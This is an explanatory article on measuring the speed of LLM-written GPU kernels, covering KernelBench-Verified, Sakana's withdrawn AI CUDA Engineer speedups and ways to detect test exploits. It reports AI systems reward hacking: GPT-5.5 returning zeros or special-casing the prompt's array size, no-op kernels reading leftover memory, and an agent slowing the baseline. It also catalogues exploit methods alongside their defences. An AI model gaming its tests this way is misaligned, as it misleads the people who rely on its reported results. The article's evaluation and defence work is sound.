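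A GPU's clock speed changes with its load and temperature. Menlo timed one matrix multiplication at 677 microseconds with the clock locked at its base speed and at 575 microseconds with it unlocked. Lin and colleagues lock the clock to make their results repeatable. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents that optimise kernels, leaves the clock unlocked but runs the competing kernels back to back and reports only ratios. During the work for *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), the timing loop paused between runs and the clock dropped, which led to a genuine speedup being retracted by mistake.

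The numbers in the test matrices can affect a kernel's measured speed. Kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library consistently seemed 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster than Sul and Ré's because NVIDIA's test program rounded the inputs to whole numbers. The chip switches fewer transistors when processing such inputs, so it draws less power and is less likely to lower its clock speed.

A single run can be unusually fast or slow, so the harness repeats the measurement and reports the median or mean and the spread. An example in Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* shows a 1.72× speedup, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.43 to 6.60 milliseconds for the kernel, against 11.20 milliseconds for the reference. *KernelFoundry* (2026) sets the number of runs by total time, so fast kernels get more runs. The GPU should do nothing else during the timing. Other agents needn't wait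 long, since *KREX* (2026) found that timing took 0.22 seconds of a typical 2.6-second test command.

Repeating a measurement can't remove an error that affects every run. Sul and Ré estimate that choices such as how to clear the cache and where to put the CUDA events can change results by up to 10 per cent. A measured speedup of 1.05× is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is faster unless the testers timed both programs in exactly the same way.

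### Checking a time against the hardware limit

A simple calculation can show that a reported time is impossible. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100:

- The arithmetic is 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion per second, it takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- The kernel reads two matrices and writes one, with 2 bytes per number. That is 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB. At 3.35 terabytes per second, the transfers take at least 0.029 milliseconds.

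The chip can do both at once, so the limit is the longer of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that reportedly took 0.1 milliseconds would have done 1,370 trillion operations per second, far above the chip's peak. Either the timer missed some of the work, or the kernel skipped some of it or used a narrower number format. The limit assumes perfect use of the Tensor Cores and no launch delay, so the lab is suspicious even of times very close to it.

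The same method can give an upper limit on the average speedup across a whole benchmark. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on the tool that NVIDIA uses to calculate these limits, compares eager PyTorch with the hardware limit on 270 KernelBench tasks, including all of Levels 1 and 2. If every kernel ran at the limit, the average speedup over eager PyTorch would be 4.3× on Level 1 and 21.6× on Level 2. Anyone who reports an average of 10× on Level 1 should therefore be able to explain which calculations the kernels avoided.

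### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a new kernel takes 3 milliseconds. With these invented baselines, it could be more than three times as fast or slightly slower:

| Baseline | Time (ms) | Speedup of the new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Eager PyTorch | 10 | 3.3× |
| `torch.compile` | 6 | 2.0× |
| `torch.compile` with TF32 | 4 | 1.3× |
| An expert's production kernel | 2.5 | 0.8× |

The right baseline is whatever the user would otherwise run. For a researcher with a new model, that is probably `torch.compile`. METR noted that the original KernelBench kernels gave a smaller average speedup than `torch.compile`. For a company that already uses a tuned attention library, the baseline should be that library.

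Changing the baseline from eager PyTorch to `torch.compile` can change a result considerably. In Zeng and colleagues' best run, the generated kernels beat eager PyTorch on 97 per cent of Level 2 tasks but `torch.compile` on only 76 per cent. On short tasks, `torch.compile` is sometimes slower than eager PyTorch because of its fixed overhead. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* therefore compares each kernel with the fastest of three baselines.

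### Averages and failed tasks

If three kernels have speedups of 1×, 1× and 100×, their arithmetic mean is 34×, although two of them are no faster. Their geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 1 × 100, is 4.6×. The geometric mean also treats gains and losses evenly, so a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it average 1×, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25×. Neither average gives the total time saved. If the tasks for the first three kernels originally took 10 milliseconds each, the total falls from 30 milliseconds to 20.1, a speedup of 1.5×.

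Averages of real results can differ just as much. In the same run by Zeng and colleagues, the kernels' speedups had an arithmetic mean of 22.2×, a geometric mean of 2.7× and a median of 1.7×.

The average also depends on how testers count failed kernels. Suppose one kernel doubles the speed, another halves it and a third gives wrong results. If the testers leave out the third, the geometric mean is 1×. METR substitutes the reference program whenever a kernel is wrong or slower than the reference, so the three speedups would be 2×, 1× and 1×, with a geometric mean of 1.26×. This method is realistic for a user who can tell which kernels to reject, but it can never show an overall slowdown. Lin and colleagues give a failed kernel a score of zero.

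When an average speedup leaves out failed tasks, a stricter correctness test can even raise it. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.5's Level 1 kernels with two tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.001, the model solved 99 per cent of the tasks with an average speedup of 0.90×. At 0.0001 it solved only 83 per cent, but the average rose to 1.25×. The average rose because the tighter tolerance mostly removed tasks with long sums, where rounding errors are larger and GPT-5.5's kernels were slow. A speedup that covers only correct kernels is therefore hard to interpret without the share of tasks solved. The fast_p score avoids this problem because it counts failed tasks in the total.

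### KernelBench-Verified

In *KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), researchers at Meta and Stanford tested whether generated kernels really beat PyTorch. They gave seven models the standard KernelBench prompt, with no feedback or chance to revise. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. The baseline was eager PyTorch on an H200.

Zhang and colleagues changed the usual test by switching on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline, which they estimate makes it more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 per cent of the tasks. They also checked each kernel on four sets of inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They did not tell the models about the three extra sets, which they used only to test correctness. Finally, they dropped three Level 2 tasks whose answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, for speedups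 of 71×, 34× and 235×.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. No model averaged 1× or more at any level:

| Model | Average speedup | Correct | Correct and faster | Less memory than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
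| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

These figures are geometric means over the correct kernels. GPT-5.5's kernels were still faster than PyTorch on about half the tasks, mainly memory-limited ones. In one task, PyTorch computes GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, with seven separate kernels. GPT-5.5 fused them into one kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast.

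Most of the fall came from the baseline. On Level 2, TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only a little further, to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on Level 1, where they cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before TF32 brought it down to 0.90×. The researchers also counted the tasks on which at least one model lost half its speedup to TF32 or failed a hidden test:

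| Tasks affected by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 baseline only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 (21.2%) |
| Hidden tests only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 (11.6%) |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 (2.4%) |
| Neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 (64.8%) |

The most extreme failure was a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the benchmark's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5's program checked whether the array measured 4,096 × 393,216, the size in the prompt. If so, it simply returned the input, for a speedup of 374×. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU kernel, so a test that changed only the shape would have missed this. Multiplying the inputs by −1 revealed the problem, because the program returned negative numbers where ReLU should give zeros.

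Checking the result against the hardware limit would also have exposed it. Reading and writing an array of this size moves about 12.9 gigabytes, which takes an H200 at least 2.7 milliseconds. A real 374× speedup would therefore mean that PyTorch took at least a second, but the Stanford lab measured PyTorch at about 7 milliseconds for its ReLU task on an H100.

The hidden tests also caught ordinary mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's normalisation kernels calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are large and nearly equal. It passed with the original inputs, but its output was off by as much as 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

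#### The code audit

After these tests, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read each one's code and look for cheating. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers accepted two of these because they had only been written for the task's input sizes, and counted the other four as hacks.

One of the four kernels calculated a loss over a 32,768 × 32,768 table of random numbers, but it multiplied each row by a value meant for a column. It only had to return the average over about a billion entries, which the error barely changed. The kernel was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

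A less clear case is GPT-5.5's kernel for running products, which stopped as soon as a product reached zero and left the rest of the row as zeros. The result is wrong only if a NaN or infinity comes later in the row. But the 4.3× speedup depends on the test data, in which the products reach zero within about 150 steps. If the products never reached zero, the kernel would have to compute all 32,768 steps.

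For each of the four tasks, the researchers removed the input sizes and values from the prompt and generated a new kernel. None of the new kernels used the earlier shortcut. The four hacks make up under 1 per cent of the 453 kernels, but the true share may be higher. Claude alone flagged another eight kernels, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for how they handled NaN and other special cases.

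#### Memory use

A faster kernel may be useless if it needs more memory than the GPU has. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory at peak than PyTorch on 82 per cent of Level 1 tasks, but on only 36 per cent of the complete networks in Level 3. Overall, 28 per cent of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch.

Saving memory often brought no speedup, because a fused kernel still has to do the matrix multiplication, which can take most of the time. Some kernels used more memory and also ran slower. In one, Gemini 3 Flash stored a small network's weight matrices in a rearranged form to speed it up. PyTorch already handles the original arrangement efficiently, so the new version used 1.81 times the memory and ran at about a quarter of the speed.

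#### Whether TF32 is a fair baseline

Most neural networks work well with TF32, and users can switch it on with one line. But the reference program given to the models used ordinary FP32, so kernels that kept full precision were compared with a baseline that used TF32. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalises kernels that call NVIDIA's matrix library.

One kernel shows how large this effect may be. GPT-5.5 left the matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library and fused the four operations after it. The program ran at 0.21 times the baseline's speed in the TF32 test, but the BF16 version ran at 1.70 times. The program in the TF32 test probably did its multiplication in full FP32, for which the chip's peak rate is about a seventh of the TF32 rate. The researchers instead attribute the result to fusion saving a smaller share of the time when the multiplication is slower, which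 could explain a small gain but not a fivefold slowdown.

In BF16, PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, which makes the comparison more even. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3, but still only 0.90× on Level 1. It also solved fewer Level 2 tasks, 84.5 per cent instead of 99. The overall figure of 0.88× therefore partly reflects the choice of precision and understates how well the model can fuse operations.

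### Results from agents and newer models

*KernelBench-Verified* measures what models could do in May 2026 without feedback from a compiler or tests. It covers only forward passes on one GPU, with three warm-up runs and ten timed runs per kernel. It leaves out `torch.compile`, and the researchers expect that including it would widen the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

The same model can do much better in a search loop. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an earlier model than GPT-5.5, on Level 2 in several ways:

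| Method | Correct | Average over eager PyTorch | Average over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46% | 0.56× | 0.51× |
| Best of ten attempts | 75% | 1.23× | 1.12× |
| Ten rounds of revision | 100% | 1.00× | 0.89× |
| LLM4LLM, 15 trials | 100% | 2.15× | 1.91× |

LLM4LLM regularly restarts the search with a short summary of what the model has learned, which keeps it from using all its attempts to repair one design. These averages aren't directly comparable with those in *KernelBench-Verified*, because Zeng and colleagues did not use its hidden tests and relied on KernelBench's own harness to catch exploits. But the rise from 0.56× to 2.15× with the same model shows that a one-attempt test can greatly understate the speedup a model can achieve.

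Two of the seven models in *KernelBench-Verified*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also did well against human experts in a kernel contest at MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems. Agents using one of these models wrote every line of code for SyFI (2026), a University of Washington research group. The group's entries took first and second place for one type of attention and third for another.

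By October 2026, agent-written kernels were also outperforming expert-written ones in direct timing tests. *JustGoal* (2026) describes agents that receive only a goal and mostly use Claude Fable 5.1. On nine input shapes for attention and mixture-of-experts layers, their kernels averaged 1.20 times the speed of those in open-source libraries. Kernels from another agent system, KDA-0.5, averaged 1.29 times on the same shapes. Nine shapes is a small sample, and the *JustGoal* agents optimised for one shape at a time, while a library kernel has to work well for many.

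## The AI CUDA Engineer and its withdrawn speedups

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels. Sakana said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. It also released them, so anyone with a suitable GPU could time them again. Within about a day, outside users had found that some of the largest reported speedups came from a fault in Sakana's tests.

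### The announcement and the median

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana AI claimed up to a fivefold speedup even over existing CUDA kernels. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company as expecting the technology to speed up both training and running AI models. But the system wrote only forward passes, so its results provided no evidence about training.

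The technical report gives much smaller typical gains. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested the system on all 250 KernelBench tasks with an H100:

| Tasks | At least as fast as eager PyTorch | Median speedup on those tasks | Median on all tasks | Median on all tasks, over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 63 of 100 | 1.52× | 1.13× | 2.53× |
| Level 2 | 93 of 100 | 1.63× | 1.54× | 1.45× |
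| Level 3 | 30 of 50 | 1.42× | 1.29× | 0.92× |
| All | 186 of 250 | 1.52× | 1.34× | 1.49× |

The 1.52× figure in the report's abstract leaves out the 64 tasks where the system failed or made things slower. On complete networks, the median kernel was slower than `torch.compile`. The report is dated 20 February but includes thanks to the user who found the fault, so Sakana must have revised it after the announcement. The table therefore shows the results after a first correction.

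### The four stages

The AI CUDA Engineer works on one PyTorch program at a time:

1. A language model rewrites the program as a plain function that receives all its weights as inputs. In the original form the weights are hidden inside an object, which made translation harder.
2. A model translates the function into CUDA. If the kernel doesn't compile or gives wrong results, another model call summarises the error for the next attempt, up to ten times. With this feedback, o1-preview translated 89 of the 100 Level 1 tasks, compared with 63 without it.
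3. An evolutionary search tries to make the kernel faster. It runs for ten rounds of four kernels each, written by a mix of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The prompt shows up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, along with profiler results. Some prompts ask the model to combine good kernels that take different approaches.
4. An archive stores the finished kernels. For a new task, the system looks up kernels for similar PyTorch code and adds them to the prompt.

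The archive improved correctness more than speed. With it, the system translated six of 15 tasks that had previously failed, but three of the new kernels only matched PyTorch's speed and the other three ran at 1% to 3% of it.

The search produced a legitimate speedup on ResNet-18, an older image network. The first translation ran at 1.04× PyTorch's speed. It still called PyTorch's routines for the convolutions and normalisation, so most of the arithmetic was unchanged. The search then fused an addition with the ReLU that follows it, which raised the speedup to 1.32×. Rearranging the threads and using shared memory raised it to 1.44×.

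### The kernel that was three times slower

A user on X called main_horse tested Sakana's kernels and helped to identify the fault. One kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150× took three times as long as PyTorch when timed again, so the claim was wrong by a factor of about 450. The kernel apparently multiplies two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The companion web page by Lange and colleagues lists a 147× speedup for that operation.

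The kernel had passed the correctness check because of the way PyTorch manages memory. When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch keeps the memory for the next array of a similar size, since asking the GPU for new memory is slow. It does not erase the old numbers. A program that calls `torch.empty` gets such a block and is supposed to overwrite it. This invented example never does:

```
torch::Tensor forward(torch::Tensor A, torch::Tensor B) {
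    auto C = torch::empty_like(A);  // old contents remain
    return C;                       // nothing computed
}
```

It can pass a test as follows:

1. The harness runs the reference program, which writes the right answer to GPU memory.
2. PyTorch marks a block that holds this answer as free, without clearing it.
3. The harness calls the new kernel, which asks for memory for its output.
4. PyTorch gives it the block from step 2.
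5. The kernel returns without filling the block.
6. The harness compares the block with the reference output and finds that they match.

The harness must still have its own copy of the answer in step 6, so the free block has to hold a second copy. In the triangular task, this second copy is probably an intermediate result from KernelBench's reference program, which multiplies the two matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. The product of two lower triangular matrices is already lower triangular, so the intermediate result is identical to the final one. PyTorch frees it when the program finishes.

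A kernel with a full multiplication routine can behave like the empty one in the example. If its launch fails, the output memory stays untouched and the call takes almost no time. The same code does the work when it launches properly, which could explain how one kernel was measured at both 150 times PyTorch's speed and a third of it.

Running the new kernel before the reference program exposes the fault, because the memory does not yet contain an answer. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab now lists this among common exploits, as a "no-op" kernel with memory reuse.

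The memory exploit is weak evidence that any model intended to cheat, although Sakana described the system as having found a way to do so. The system generated 40 kernels per task and its search favoured the fastest ones that passed, so the exploit could arise from a single broken kernel that happened to return the old answer.

### The apology and the revised figures

Sakana posted a statement on X, which is reproduced under the date 22 February in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of notes in Japanese. The company thanked main_horse and said that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had made its tests more robust and would revise the paper. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

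David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the gain was closer to 10 to 100 per cent in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1× to 2×, a range that includes the medians in the revised report.

The company's two largest claimed speedups shrank. The companion page gives a 381× speedup for instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of each image separately. In the revised report by Lange and colleagues, the best kernel for this operation reaches 4.1×. The speedup for the triangular multiplication fell from 147× to between 0.44× and 4.4×, depending on how the researchers set up the search.

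But the revised report still advertised speedups of at least 50×. Sakana had fixed the memory fault and kept the original KernelBench tasks, some of which allowed other shortcuts. The September 2025 paper on robust-kbench by Lange and colleagues lists all three of these tasks as compromised:

| Task | Speedup in the revised report | Why so large a speedup was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a diagonal matrix | 57× | The reference builds a full matrix of mostly zeros |
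| 3D transposed convolution, mean, softmax, tanh | 84× | The output is a constant |
| 3D convolution, group normalisation, mean | up to 128× | The output is always zero |

The first kernel computes the right result for any input. Its speedup is real but comes from the same wasteful reference program that led to CUDA-L1's 64× result. In the third task, group normalisation shifts each group of numbers so that its mean is zero. The program then takes the mean of all the numbers, which is also zero at PyTorch's default settings.

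The second task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, so the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times a fixed factor. The September paper shows a kernel that exploits this for a speedup of 124×. Its code still contains loops for the whole convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. A comment in the code reads "Since we're applying softmax to a single value, it's always 1.0". The shortcut evidently came from this reasoning, which is correct, so the fault lies more with the task than with the model.

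Sakana has since replaced the announcement on its website with the title and abstract of the September paper by Lange and colleagues, which do not include the claim of 10 to 100 times speedups. The companion page changed later and still showed speedups of 381× and 147× in November 2025.

### Warning signs before publication

People disagreed about whether Sakana should have caught the fault. On the Japanese page at Scrapbox, the AI researcher Shane Gu criticised the company for announcing the results without running even basic tests. Another user, Kyo Takano, responded to the harsher attacks by saying that the old result had slipped through because the kernel behaved unexpectedly. He thought such a fault could be detected only afterwards and was certainly not deliberate.

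There is no sign that it was deliberate. Halfacree mentions that Sakana had thrown out some early results that reused a PyTorch answer. This remark probably comes from the revised report, since other figures in the article match that report, so it is weak evidence that the company knew about the problem before the launch.

Sakana could have inspected its few most extreme results by hand, so the claim that nobody could have detected the fault in advance is harder to defend. METR had inspected kernels this way and published a very similar case six days earlier.

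A rough calculation also rules out the 147× speedup. A kernel that skips all the zeros in two triangular matrices needs about a sixth of the multiplications in a full matrix multiplication. If PyTorch's full multiplication ran at only half of the chip's peak rate, a kernel that skipped the zeros and ran at the peak rate would be 12 times as fast, or about 90 times if it also switched from FP32 to TF32. Tri Dao, the creator of FlashAttention, reportedly put Sakana's results at around 30 times the theoretical maximum.

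There were other signs in Sakana's own data. One kernel for the convolution task whose answer is always zero was already 112 times as fast as PyTorch straight after translation, when the prompt asked only for a correct kernel and the search for speed had not begun. Lange and colleagues cite METR's work on filtering out faulty tasks, but they used all 250 tasks "as-is" to keep their results comparable with KernelBench's. They write that they checked their top kernels for accuracy and for trivial or exploitative code, yet the three tasks above stayed among the highlights.

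### robust-kbench

For the September paper, Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. The average speedup was 3.13×, or 1.49× without the contaminated tasks.

They had excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, about twice as many as METR removed from all three levels. Some tasks failed a measured check, for example because their output hardly changed with the input. They excluded about 60 only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that the reference program was inefficient or contained redundant steps. One of these is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, which is an ordinary sequence to fuse. The 1.49× figure may therefore leave out some real speedups along with the false ones.

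The paper replaces those tasks with a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It has nine forward operations from a small network that recognizes MNIST digits, from ResNet and from language models such as Llama. Four also have a backward pass. The harness tests each kernel with several random seeds, and most tasks come with more than one input size and set of starting weights. A kernel for one linear layer, for instance, is timed with 128 inputs and 10 outputs but must also work with 4,096 of each. The timer makes 25 warm-up runs and averages the times of the next 2,000.

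These are some of the best kernels, measured on an H100:

| Operation | Over eager PyTorch | Over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, forward | 12.52× | 0.18× |
| Llama RMS normalisation, forward | 3.93× | 2.39× |
| ResNet block, forward | 2.49× | 2.59× |
| Llama feedforward block, forward | 1.00× | 1.02× |
| MNIST cross-entropy, forward | 0.91× | 24.87× |
| MNIST linear layer with ReLU, backward | 1.20× | 1.87× |
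| MNIST linear layer, backward | 1.19× | 1.84× |
| MNIST max pooling, backward | 1.14× | 1.09× |
| MNIST cross-entropy, backward | 0.97× | 1.98× |

A kernel's speedup depends on the choice of baseline, which better correctness tests do not settle. The layer normalisation kernel is the fastest in the table by one measure, but a user who already runs `torch.compile` would find it more than five times slower. The cross-entropy kernel is slower than eager PyTorch, but 25 times as fast as `torch.compile` because `torch.compile` performs so badly on that small task.

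The backward gains are small, but the search clearly helped to get them. When the researchers sampled 40 kernels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the search, the best ones for three of the four backward tasks ran at 0.01 to 0.23 times PyTorch's speed, and none worked for the fourth. The researchers suggest that models' training data contains few backward kernels, and that fusion is harder when the kernel must also recompute intermediate results.

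#### Three language-model checkers

The new system also screens kernels before testing them on the GPU. One language model predicts whether the code will compile, another looks for memory errors, and a third looks for numerical errors. In each round, the system writes eight kernels and sends the four with the most votes to the GPU for testing.

Another model wrote the checkers' prompts and improved them over 20 rounds, using summaries of their mistakes. The researchers used 30 kernels for each checker, with equal numbers of good and bad ones, so guessing would be right half the time:

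| Checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compilation | 0.82 |
| Memory access | 0.80 |
| Numerical results | 0.73 |

The checkers kept their accuracy on roughly 20 kernels they had not seen. With so few kernels, the gap between 0.80 and 0.73 is about two verdicts.

Even imperfect checkers can save GPU time. With them, the share of forward kernels passing the GPU tests rose from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent. Most of the benefit came from spotting code that would not compile. Screening takes about 1.5 minutes per round, while compiling, testing and timing the four chosen kernels takes about six. The complete search cost about $5 per kernel in model fees, a third of the February figure.

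The checkers would be a poor defence against another memory exploit, though, so the system still depends on the harness to reject false results. The numerical checker is the least accurate and misjudges more than a quarter of kernels. The instructions for writing the memory checker's prompt gave the example of a kernel that allocates more memory than the GPU has, not one that returns old data.

#### Other sizes and other chips

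The researchers also timed the finished kernels on input sizes not used in the search. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage, but the kernels for layer normalisation and the linear layer with ReLU lost speed, which suggests that the search had tuned them too closely to one size. Changing the chip also reduced speedups. The ResNet kernel's speedup over eager PyTorch fell from 2.49× on the H100 to 1.34× on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and the speedup of the backward kernel for max pooling fell from 1.14× to 0.92×. Someone with a different GPU would have to time these kernels again and might need to repeat the search.

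## Detecting kernels that exploit their tests

A search that keeps the fastest kernel to pass its tests also selects for kernels that exploit faults in those tests. If one generated kernel in a hundred triggers a fault that makes it look 50 times as fast as PyTorch, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one such kernel. Later attempts may then copy it. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) saw such copying so regularly in their agents at NVIDIA that they counted inherited exploits separately from new ones. On SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 per cent of their agents' submissions for reward hacking.

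A model can write a kernel that exploits its tests without intending to, since a broken kernel can pass its tests by luck. Other kernels are hard to explain as accidents, such as the 374× ReLU program, which took its shortcut only for the exact array size in the prompt. A test harness has to reject both kinds, which doesn't require knowing what the model intended.

### Exploits of the output check

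A kernel can pass the output check without computing the answer if the harness leaves the answer in memory, as Sakana's did. It can also pass by changing the inputs. Some kernels overwrite their input array with zeros, and if the harness then runs the reference program on the same array, the two outputs match. The harness can detect this by checking whether the inputs changed, and prevent it by giving each program a separate copy of them.

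Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that passed its tests by returning meaningless numbers. An agent at Wafer, a start-up that works on AI-written kernels, wrote the kernel to fuse a linear layer, dropout (which sets random entries to zero) and softmax on AMD's MI300X chip. Its measured speed was 104.89 times PyTorch's.

The kernel kept a row of 16,384 numbers in shared memory. At 4 bytes each, they filled all 65,536 bytes that the chip allows, and two small arrays for the softmax needed another 256. ROCm 6, the version of AMD's GPU software that Wafer was using, launched the kernel anyway, and the two arrays used memory that the kernel had never set. The output still passed because the entries of a softmax over 16,384 classes add up to 1, so a typical correct entry is about 0.00006, well below the tolerance of 0.001.

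The team became suspicious of the running time, 0.020 milliseconds. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 69 billion operations, so the chip would have had to run at about 20 times its peak rate for 32-bit numbers. (Wafer's post says roughly 1,000 times, which appears to be a mistake.) The kernel then passed all of Wafer's existing checks a second time. One of them ran the kernel repeatedly to compare timings but discarded the outputs. Wafer changed it to require bit-identical outputs for identical inputs. The kernel fails this check because the contents of the stray memory vary between runs. ROCm 7 does not launch the kernel.

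A repeatability test rejects correct kernels that use atomic additions and accepts a kernel that always returns zeros. This task's tolerance would also have accepted that kernel, so it needed tightening too.

### Exploits of the clock

A program can also compute the right answer while the clock isn't running, or interfere with the clock itself:

| What the program does | How it shows | What stops it |
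|---|---|---|
| Runs the work on another CUDA stream or CPU thread | The time rises when the harness waits for all work to finish | Wait for every stream, and count the threads |
| Returns a placeholder that computes only when the harness compares it | The output is not an ordinary PyTorch array | Check the output's type before accepting the time |
| Stores its first result and returns it again | Only the first run takes a realistic time | Use new inputs at a new memory address in each run |
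| Replaces the timing functions | The time disagrees with an outside clock | Time from a separate process |
| Slows down the baseline | The baseline is faster when timed alone | Run the baseline in its own process |

Lin and colleagues give an example with a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernel launches so that a program can replay them with less overhead. The kernel ran once during the recording and put the right answer in the output array. But the graph did not capture that launch, so the timed replays did nothing. The researchers call this exploit sophisticated, though a programmer could easily make the same mistake.

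Slowing the baseline inflates a kernel's speedup, which is the baseline's run time divided by the kernel's. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told an agent to cheat on a pooling task. The agent found the reference program in memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862×. A milder trick is to switch TF32 on for the new kernel and off again before the baseline runs. Zhong and colleagues report this pattern in at least nine in ten of the Level 1 results sampled from CUDA Agent's public archive. Some of CUDA Agent's speedup may therefore come from TF32, despite the system's safeguards.

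Defences against test exploits can slow legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues ban all extra CUDA streams, which also rules out programs that use them to overlap independent work. They consider this acceptable because large-language-model kernels gain little from extra streams.

### Programs without a new kernel

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four exploits with KernelBench v0.1. Two of them break the rule that the model must write new code. In one, the program calls PyTorch or cuBLAS instead. In the other, it contains a CUDA kernel but never calls it. The remaining two exploits are memory reuse and faulty synchronisation of the timer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports disguised ways of breaking the new-code rule that were seen in training. One program let PyTorch do the computation and passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it.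 Another added zeros and multiplied by ones.

These programs return correct results, so no output test can catch them. Their speedup is often close to 1×. They do the most damage in training, where a model can be rewarded for correctness without learning to write kernels. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called "lazy optimization", in which the model produces trivially correct code instead of a meaningful speedup.

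Hari and colleagues read the profiler's list of kernels that ran and reject a program if every name belongs to a library, but a program with a single custom copying kernel would pass this check. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* instead traces which parts of the source code can run and has a language model judge whether they do real work. Submissions can also evade source checks, since Lin and colleagues found some that hid compiled machine code in a text string.

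### Exploits of regular inputs

A result computed over a large array of random test data can be very predictable. For example, the mean squared difference between two arrays of a billion random numbers between 0 and 1 is always close to 1/6, typically within 0.00001. A kernel that returns 0.1667 without reading either array passes at a tolerance of 0.001, however many times the harness draws new numbers. A kernel that averages only a small sample of the entries can also pass.

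A kernel that exploits predictable test inputs, by returning a fixed number or averaging a small sample, usually runs faster than the chip could read the data. Changing the input distribution makes these shortcuts fail. If the harness multiplies one array by a random factor, the correct answer is no longer a fixed number, and if a few entries hold most of the total, a small sample gives the wrong average. KernelBench v0.1 includes a function that draws inputs from several distributions, but its tasks use only one by default.

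### Where specialisation becomes cheating

Most fast kernels are specialised in some way. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues defend a GPT-5.5 kernel that works only for up to 64 channels, the number the task uses. With a fixed limit, the compiler can write out the loop in full and keep every intermediate value in registers, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. A model in service has a fixed number of channels, so the limit does no harm. But the values passing through the model change with every request, so a kernel that relies on particular values will eventually return a wrong answer.

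Badly designed tasks are harder to classify. One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean of that single number and applies GELU. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the subtraction gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. A kernel can therefore skip the computation and write zeros. Hari and colleagues concede that this is arguably a valid optimisation, but they dropped the task because it doesn't measure what it was meant to.

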